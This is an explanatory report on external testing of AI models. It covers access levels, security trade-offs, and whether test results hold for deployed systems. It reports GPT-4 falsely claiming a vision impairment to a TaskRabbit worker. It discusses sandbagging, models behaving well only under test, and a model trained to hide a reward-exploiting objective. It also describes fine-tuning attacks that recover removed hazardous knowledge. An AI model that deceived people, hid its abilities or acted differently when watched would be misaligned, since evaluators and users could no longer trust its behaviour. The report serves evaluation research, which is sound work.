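# External testing of AI systems through restricted access, and whether the results hold for the deployed model

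## What external evaluation is, and the step from a test to a deployed system

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by people outside the company that developed it. These evaluators rarely have a copy of the model. The developer runs it on its own computers, and the evaluators send it questions and tasks through a connection that the developer sets up and can restrict. The public then uses a product that contains the same model or a later version of it. A test result directly describes only what the evaluators tested, so anyone who wants to rely on it for the product needs a further argument that it applies there too. That argument can fail in several ways.

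### GPT-4 in 2023

An early case is GPT-4. Before releasing it in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether the model could replicate on its own by acquiring money and computing power, setting up copies of itself and continuing to run without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the set-up. GPT-4 by itself only produces text, so ARC put it inside a simple program that ran the code the model wrote, let it reason in writing before acting, and let it delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and getting people on the errand site TaskRabbit to do small jobs. When one TaskRabbit worker asked whether the client was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and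 the worker solved the CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep bots out) for it.

ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI published that finding along with its limitations. ARC had tested several early versions but not the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks in question). The released version could also take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. A "reliable judgement" about the model at launch would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

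So the evidence showed only that some early versions of GPT-4, run in a simple program and without special training, failed at these tasks. It did not show that the version people could use would fail too. This is a historical case, not a description of how companies arrange tests today. ARC's team is now METR, a separate non-profit, whose recent work includes reviews of the risk reports that the AI company Anthropic writes about its own models. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still find that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

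### Who tests, and through what

Some evaluators work for governments, for example at the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others work for non-profits like METR or for specialist firms that developers hire. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular, and SecureBio, which has a test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that doesn't depend on the result, though some decline it.

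Academics are also a large group, but they have had less access to models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers. Of the 18 by academic researchers, ten studied models that anyone could download and five studied a model through a developer's interface. Only one relied on the internal access that company researchers normally have.

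A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An evaluator could download them if the developer allowed it. Developers save the weights repeatedly during and after training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. An evaluator who starts work before release usually tests a checkpoint that may not be the final one.

Testers usually connect to a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another, so they can automate thousands of prompts. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a paper that presents a set of abstract visual puzzles, tested GPT-4 this way. It gave the model's name as "gpt-4", set the temperature (the amount of randomness in the answers) to zero and left the other settings at their defaults. Each request had a "user" part for the question and a "system" part, called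 the system prompt, for general instructions. In a finished product, the company writes the system prompt and most users never see it.

A product usually has more layers. Developers use classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to block dangerous requests or answers. A harness is the program that lets a model carry out tasks rather than just answer, and it includes prompts, tools, memory and control logic. ARC's loop was a simple harness.

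### Why developers keep the weights

Developers restrict access to their models partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had already made the safety argument at length. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its protections or pass the weights on to others, and the developer cannot take them back after discovering a danger.

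Publishing most of the software and withholding the risky part does not work as a compromise either. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive outputs. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the chatbot.

Shevlane proposed an alternative he called structured access, which lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides who may use it and for what, monitors how it is used, and can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3.

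This was a proposal about releasing AI safely, and outside testing was a side issue in it, though Shevlane did suggest that researchers could send an analysis tool to the developer, who would run it on the private model and return the results. Bucknall and Trager made outside research the main question. They asked how little access researchers could manage with, interviewed twelve of them, and proposed a "research API" with deeper functions for people the developer has reason to trust. (Levels of access run from reading a model's answers to retraining it and inspecting its internals.)

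Two of their requests are important even though they sound clerical: tell researchers which model they are talking to, and keep old versions available. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings of its answers. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the developer had not trained the model that way, so the explanations no longer held.

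Structured access exists to stop users from modifying a model, stripping its protections and drawing out its worst outputs, but a thorough evaluator needs to do all three. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the balance between research access and developers' worries about theft and misuse as unsolved. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

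### A model and a system

People use names like "GPT-4" and "Claude" to mean either a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is what users reach, which includes the model plus its instructions, filters, tools, hosting, and any routing that sends different requests to different models. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it. The same weakness can look different in each. A model that invents facts may make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot built on that model may make up a refund policy.

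Shevlane gives an example of how easily an application developer can change a system's behavior without changing the model's weights. The developer wants a chatbot that only discusses mathematics, so the application inserts a short script before each user's question. The script contains two mathematics questions with their answers, then a question about a US election with the reply that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. If the model follows the pattern, it will decline questions about politics. An evaluator who tested only the application might conclude that the model knows nothing about elections, while testing only the bare model would not reveal that the application refuses to discuss them.

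### The argument from the test to the product

When evaluators report that a model has some property, a regulator or customer may want to conclude that the product has it too. That conclusion follows if five premises hold, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

1. Measurement: the test measured the property in question. This fails when a quiz that should gauge help with biological weapons really gauges textbook biology.
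2. Identity: the developer serves the model that the evaluators tested. This fails when evaluators test a checkpoint in March, and the developer trains it for another month and releases the result with the same tools and filters.
3. Configuration: the parts around the model do not change the result. This fails when a model that could not locate a chemical supplier in the test reaches users, weights unchanged, with a web search tool attached.
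4. Conduct: the model acts alike when nobody is testing it. This fails when a model admits its mistakes in a task that looks like a test and hides them from paying customers.
5. Persistence: all this stays true. This fails when everything matched on release day and the developer loosens a filter six weeks later.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raised the worry about biology quizzes. It also asks whether hacking contests test real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving. The supplier example is invented, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a similar case. A tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a purchase check and a planner for chemical synthesis. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combined system found alternative compounds that were for sale. Much of this result depended on the tools, which a test of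 the model alone would have left out.

Test results can stop holding for a deployed system even if the developer does not decide to change it. Singapore AISI recommends monitoring after release because the system's behaviour may shift as connected services, users' habits and the outside environment change.

Conduct is the exception, because more testing of the same kind does not help. If a model behaves well whenever it picks up signs of a test, further runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. Partly for this reason, OpenAI gave several outside groups access to its models' written reasoning so that they could look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that has detected a test.

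If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it. GPT-4 at launch, for example, may well have been just as bad at replicating as the versions ARC tested. The conclusion needs all five premises, so small doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure of all five. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. A developer with sloppy version records is probably sloppy about filters too.

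How much a mismatch matters also depends on the property being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was about the same before and after training with human feedback. For that sort of knowledge, test results from the earlier checkpoint would have held for the later one. But OpenAI specifically trained the model to refuse malicious requests, so a test of refusals before that training would have missed the change.

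### Different claims need different tests

There is therefore no single right thing to hand an evaluator. It depends on what the evaluator is supposed to establish.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the evaluator should test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Even with expert effort, nobody can get this model to plan a working attack | A version without refusals or filters, at least as capable as the served one, with good tools |
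| Safeguard strength | Attackers cannot get dangerous help out of the product | The whole served system, with its refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Behavioural tendency | The model does not conceal its errors | The final weights with the served instructions, in tasks that resemble real use |
| Comparison | The new model is no more dangerous than the old one | Fixed versions of both, in the same harness, with equal effort |

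Developers' safety frameworks already separate capability from safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually assess first whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and then, if it has, whether its safeguards are good enough.

For the capability stage, developers sometimes provide a helpful-only model, which they have trained to answer every request, harmful ones included. OpenAI had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on such a version when it assessed GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. If the helpful-only model fails at a task with nothing holding it back, the filtered product should fail as well, provided that the product has no better weights or tools. Identity need not hold exactly in this case. It is enough that the tested model is at least as strong as the served one. (With GPT-4 the difference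 ran the wrong way, since the released version was the stronger.)

Testing a helpful-only model provides no evidence about safeguards, because they have been removed, and little evidence about behavioural tendencies. The training that makes a model answer everything may also change how readily it lies or flatters, so dishonesty in a helpful-only model is weak evidence about the version that customers get. OpenAI seems to accept at least the point about safeguards, since it gave organisations testing for biological and cyber risks models both with and without safety protections.

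The opposite mistake, reporting a finding about safeguards as a limit on capability, is probably easier to make. An evaluator with ordinary API access might ask a hundred questions about pathogens and record a low score because the product refuses nearly all of them. If the evaluator reports that score as the most the model can do, the claim will fail once someone finds a wording that gets past the refusals.

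Comparisons between models can be more reliable than individual scores, because errors that affect both models can cancel. If a weak harness lowers two models' scores equally, their ranking may still be right. But if a newer model is much better at using tools, a harness without tools hides most of its advantage. Comparing reports by different evaluators is even less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this to a lack of technical standards, which leaves each assessor to design and analyse tests in its own way.

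## Levels of access and what each allows an evaluator to do

Evaluators can run only the tests that the developer's interface permits. Researchers usually sort interfaces into three kinds. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal signals. White-box access lets them read and change everything inside the model.

People define these access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in their definition of white-box access, but list fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add a fourth level for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, "de facto white-box", where the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. Readers of a test report that mentions only "grey-box access"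 can't tell what the evaluator was able to do, so it is safer to describe access by the operations it allows.

### From reading answers to retraining the model

Every evaluator can at least sample, which means sending a prompt and receiving one answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a different answer next time. Sampling is enough for question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke forbidden behaviour). But evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so, as Charnock and colleagues point out, results depend on the evaluator's elicitation technique, meaning how well they draw out the model's strongest performance or worst behaviour.

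Even sampling lets a competitor collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. RUSI cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. OpenAI alleged abuse of an ordinary API rather than a break-in.

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately did badly. The reasoning may also contain dangerous planning that never appears in the answer. Sharing it creates a risk for the developer, because it is more material that a competitor could use for distillation.

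The developer can also switch off the classifiers or substitute a helpful-only model without changing the interface. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the evaluator only exchanges text with the model. This change is probably the most useful thing a developer can add for a capability test. But a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack.

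Log-probabilities are the first level of access beyond the model's text output. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.6. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs many samples to estimate this probability. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can get it from a single request if the model answers directly.

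An evaluator can also use these numbers to learn about the model's design. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into scores for a vocabulary that is usually much larger than the list. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and an evaluator who collects enough complete sets of them can calculate the length of the internal list. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others on recovering architectural details in this way.

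Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. An evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to detect signs of lying or deliberate underperformance. The evaluator can also edit the activations. Tlaie and Farrell, for instance, describe adding a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern, to the activations to make the model more cautious, and then measuring how its answers change.

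A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. With gradients, an evaluator can search systematically for a prompt that makes the model fail. Tlaie and Farrell also propose using them to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. But access to activations and gradients also makes a model easier to reverse engineer. Charnock and colleagues think that in the worst case an attacker could recover some of the weights.

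Fine-tuning is useful because safety training can teach a model to refuse dangerous tasks without removing its ability to do them. An evaluator who trains the model on a dangerous task gets a better idea of what a determined attacker could get it to do. If customers can fine-tune the product, the evaluator needs to do so too, or customers will be able to do more with the model than the evaluator could. An evaluator with full white-box access can also write the loss function, the formula that determines what training rewards and penalises. Developers worry that the evaluator's data and methods for removing safeguards would be just as useful to an attacker who obtained them.

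### Documents, logs and staff

None of these operations reveals how the developer trained the model or what surrounds it in the product. Some researchers call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of things a developer could open to an auditor, including system prompts, summaries of training data, records of earlier checkpoints, logs from deployed systems, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. It also lists two versions of the model itself, one with minimal safeguards and the one that customers use.

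Much of this information helps evaluators check premises that they cannot settle by querying the model. An evaluator could sample from a checkpoint for a month without learning that customers get a different one, but the checkpoint history would show it. Routing policies help evaluators check the configuration premise. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare the computing power a developer declares with the amount in its logs, because a large gap might indicate an undisclosed training run.

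The documents are sensitive too. RUSI rates access to training data as a high risk for what it calls capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about how a model was made to build a similar one. An attacker could also use earlier test results to learn which weaknesses the developer already knows about.

When outsiders can't run a test, they can sometimes review documents about it instead. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that anyone could do with it. OpenAI judged that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so it spent several weeks sharing outputs and details of its method with outside assessors, and changed the final fine-tuning process after their feedback. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch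 implementation errors that only show up when someone runs the test.

### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things often grouped under "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it, so the table below lists only what the higher levels add.

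| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the classifiers themselves |
| Training data | Excluded sources; dual-use topics (useful for good or harm); the specification of intended behaviour; areas covered in fine-tuning | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
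| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and sampling | Design of the harness, including filters on outside information |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; filter design and refusal logic; performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets with adversarial prompts; rules for employee access |
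| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Intended use | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Releases with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The levels correspond to Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The figure of 20 business days also comes from the Code.

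Charnock and colleagues' descriptions of the access levels seem inconsistent in places. They describe AL1 as involving "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. They also write that AL1 evaluators won't have time to re-run tests or design their own, even though AL1 has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. They list reading activations as a grey-box operation but don't include it in AL2, the grey-box level.

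RUSI uses the same three labels but puts raw chain of thought and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. So two evaluators could both report AL1 access when only one could read the model's raw chain of thought. The labels work as a rough guide, but a test report still needs to list what the evaluator had access to.

### When the package is uneven

Developers can be generous on one dimension of access and strict on another. Suppose an evaluator has a helpful-only model but only four days to test it. The model access fits AL1, but the time falls short of every level. Short tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. If the evaluator gets a workable attack plan out of the model on the second day, the short deadline doesn't weaken that finding. Finding nothing would be poor evidence that the model is safe, because four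 days is hardly enough to build a good harness, fix the tests that break and try a second approach.

Another evaluator might have log-probabilities, which belong to AL2, but no description of the safeguards, which even AL1 requires. If the model assigns a high probability to a dangerous answer, the evaluator can't say whether customers would ever see it, because a classifier might block it. If the probability is low, the evaluator can't tell whether that results from training or from one sentence in the system prompt that the developer could later delete.

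Charnock and colleagues conclude that the dimensions don't really substitute for one another. A backdoor, for example, may be very hard to find by querying a model, even with the whole training dataset to hand. They do see some room for trade-offs: log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, since the evaluator needs fewer samples to reach a reliable figure. Background information can also save time at the start, although it is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it. Their conclusion seems right, because log-probabilities speed up a measurement the evaluator could have made with more samples but can't supply a missing fact about the product.

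A longer test strengthens the measurement premise but can weaken the identity premise. If the developer keeps working on the model during a 20-day test, the released version may differ from the one the evaluator received.

The best combination of access also depends on the evaluator's question. Bucknall and Trager found that the access researchers need varies greatly between research areas. For a test of a product's filters, the bare model's gradients would help less than a description of how the filters work.

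### How much a clean test can rule out

Time and rate limits (caps on how many requests an evaluator may send) also restrict what a perfect score can show. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any test without a failure, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

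At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures daily. The true number might be zero, but a test of 300 trials can't establish that, because it can easily miss rare failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, 300 trials will show no failures 97% of the time.

The table below shows how much an evaluator's limits affect the bound. The set-ups are invented, and in each the evaluator works around the clock and never sees a failure.

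| Set-up | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of trials | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Hour-long tasks, ten at a time, for four days | 960 | 0.31% | 3,100 |
| Ten requests a minute for four days | 57,600 | 0.0052% | 52 |
| Ten requests a minute for four weeks | 403,200 | 0.00074% | 7 |

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one per million would take about three million trials without a failure. At ten requests a minute, that is almost seven months of testing.

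This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not 300 independent trials of a product. The bound also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't pick prompts at random but keep trying until they find one that works, then reuse it.

Log-probabilities can help here because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a rare output to appear. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a dangerous request with a particular four-token phrase that begins a harmful reply. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can supply the phrase and read off how likely each token was, given the ones before it. If the four probabilities are 0.001, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, they multiply to 0.0001, which is 1 in 10,000. (With logarithms, the evaluator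 adds them instead of multiplying.)

This method has limits too. The evaluator can only check phrases they think of, and a model can word a harmful reply in many ways, so adding up the probabilities of a few distinct wordings gives only a minimum for the probability of the harmful behaviour as a whole. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on that reasoning, so the evaluator has to average over many samples of it. The interface might not report probabilities for unlikely tokens. Log-probabilities also reveal rare answers only to prompts the evaluator has chosen, so they miss harmful behaviour that appears only on prompts nobody tried.

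### The case for limiting access

Developers have legitimate security reasons to restrict access. RUSI set them out after three workshops in late 2025, drawing on 39 experts who included staff from AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The basic worry is that any account a developer opens for an outsider could give a competitor, a criminal group or a foreign state another way in. An intruder might steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or find ways round its safeguards. Mistakes are also a risk, since an evaluator might store a sensitive file carelessly or the developer might forget to close an account when the test ends.

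RUSI rates how much each type of access adds to each of these risks. It rates ordinary querying as a medium risk for theft, because of distillation, and a high risk for getting round safeguards. Reading a model's internals, including its weights, is a high risk for theft. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, since someone could remove the safety controls or plant a backdoor that affects every later user.

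Some of these threats have precedents. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of a chatbot that other companies had connected to their customer databases and used them to take large amounts of data. The LLaMA case is the closer match because the developer had given copies to people it had approved and couldn't get them back. RUSI doesn't claim that all its examples come from evaluations, and it describes some of the threats as hypothetical and the ratings as indicative. The ratings are expert judgements about what could go wrong and don't measure how often evaluators have leaked anything.

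The Frontier Model Forum, presenting the developers' position, says evaluators should get relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and weights protected. Evaluators should also show that they can handle privileged access securely before they receive it. The Forum is wary of detailed documents about safeguards because these could help someone exploit those safeguards. It adds that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

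Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff time is also a problem, because someone at the company has to set up secure access and supervise it, and the people who know how to do that may be busy.

Most of the proposed protections come from other industries. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run grey-box or white-box operations through an interface, so the weights never leave. The developer can also use accounts that expire automatically, give evaluators only the permissions their test requires, and review their queries for signs of distillation. Sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on site. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. RUSI makes developers responsible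 for the technical controls and treats most of the procedures and contract terms as a joint duty. It also suggests secure enclaves (hardware-isolated computing areas). To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard terms.

The case for limiting access is strongest where a mistake is permanent, as with a copy of the weights. It is much weaker for withholding a system prompt, since RUSI rates every risk from access to a system's configuration, which includes the prompt, as medium or lower. It also does little to justify very short tests. Expiry dates reduce exposure, but the main drawbacks of longer tests that Charnock and colleagues identify are staff supervision and release delays. They argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle the remaining risk. RUSI likewise opposes blanket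 restrictions and wants controls matched to the type of access.

### What evaluators received in practice

Published reports on 2025 models show outside evaluators getting much less time than these proposals call for. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, that is too little time for AL1, whatever else the evaluators were able to do. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

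For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints and some of its own test results, and agreed not to retain their data where the work required it. Some groups also had versions of the model without safeguards, or the raw chain of thought. Most of this access falls under AL1. OpenAI did not say how much time each group had. By default, OpenAI offers models that it intends to make public or that are ready for production, and gives deeper access only when an evaluation calls for it.

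Developers sometimes gave evaluators little information. In one case in 2025, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take it on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation more detail about safeguards, including several versions of their safety classifiers, scores, design details and known vulnerabilities. This is more than most evaluators get and includes parts of AL2.

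In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on any closed model. They relied on public information, though, so private arrangements may have gone further. They also say AL2 is already the state of the art, but they don't identify any evaluator who had all of that access at once. Their examples of fine-tuning and log-probability access date from 2023, while the classifier access is from 2025.

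In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models. RUSI points out that the programme doesn't cover evaluations outside cybersecurity. As of May 2026, RUSI still described decisions about access as ad hoc, with no shared international standard for what an outside evaluator should get.

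## What evaluators have found with deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving evaluators more than a question-and-answer interface. It surveys earlier research and reports no audits of its own. Later experiments have tested parts of its argument. The results strongly support giving evaluators fine-tuning access, but they provide much weaker support for letting evaluators read a model's internals, at least with current tools.

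### The case against relying on queries

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so queries can prove that a fault exists but can't prove on their own that a model has none. Even 300 trials without a failure don't rule out a rare one.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box results can mislead even about the prompts evaluators try. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer. An evaluator who sees only a refusal also can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter.

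Access to a model's internals should remove some of these limits, for example by letting evaluators use gradients to search for prompts that make the model fail. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from such searches, although researchers ran them on a model they could download and then found that the same prompts worked on the closed models. So gradients make attacks stronger, but evaluators can sometimes get this benefit without gradients from the model under test. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that gradient methods are harder to apply to text than to images, because a prompt is made of separate tokens and can't change by tiny amounts.

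Their example for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) is a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box evaluator can only compare the answers that conservative and liberal users get, one example at a time. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can train a probe on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the probe fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter them. But the probe will rarely fail, because a capable model is likely to encode a political view that the user has just stated, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model flatters anyone.

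The remaining premises are that fine-tuning can restore abilities that safety training has hidden, and that documents about training and deployment help evaluators choose tests and trace faults to their causes. Casper and colleagues conclude, more modestly than their title suggests, that white-box access and documents allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, and that audits should state what access the auditors had.

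*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system under audit, lets evaluators use the same test on models with quite different designs, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues mostly agree, since they don't propose dropping queries. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the evaluator queries the system that customers use and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

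### Fine-tuning and hidden knowledge

The best evidence for deeper access comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Che, Casper and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta lets anyone download, and tried to make it forget hazardous biology. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

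They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself: two disturbed its internal numbers, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The table shows the share of hazardous-biology questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best checkpoint from each of four unlearning methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
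|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Five attacks recovered almost none of the knowledge that Representation Rerouting was meant to remove, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that it was gone. Tampering recovered nearly all of it. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering much better, but it damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

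Fine-tuning probably uncovered biology that the model still knew. Some of the training data consisted of biology papers, so the model could have learned the subject again from them, but this is unlikely given how little training the recovery took. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

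Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning attacks are informative even for a product whose users can't fine-tune it, because they give a cautious estimate of what users could achieve with prompts, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

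Fine-tuning gives a useful estimate of the maximum risk, but the estimate can be too low or too high. The secret attack scored higher than fine-tuning on five models. With Representation Rerouting, fine-tuning scored 66%, more than twice as high as any of the five prompt attacks. A developer could fairly object if a regulator treated that 66% as the score ordinary users could reach.

All of these models derive from one small model, and the test was multiple-choice. Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine versions of the same model, most of which other people had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one kind of attack predicts success with the other. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks of this kind into a shared toolkit. It measures how harmful a model becomes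 after tampering and how well it still works, so it would reveal a defence that succeeds only by damaging the model.

### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Auditing games are harder than unlearning experiments, in which the evaluator knows what to look for. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another has to find it without knowing how the model was trained. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model, and had learned to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

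*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models for this reason. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three harmless models, one overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger.

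The blue team had the weights of five models and 160 person-hours to find the two underperformers. At first it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't train the models. With these methods, it classified one of the five correctly. It accused all three harmless models of underperforming and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers.

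Transcripts didn't help with Cedar because the red team had trained it to copy a weaker model's real mistakes, so nothing in them looked deliberate. Prompting was also misleading, because even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the harmless models' scores. The probes gave clear signs of deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to overrule its other evidence. The blue team had the internal access that Casper and colleagues recommend, but it had no good way to tell the probes' correct signal from a false alarm.

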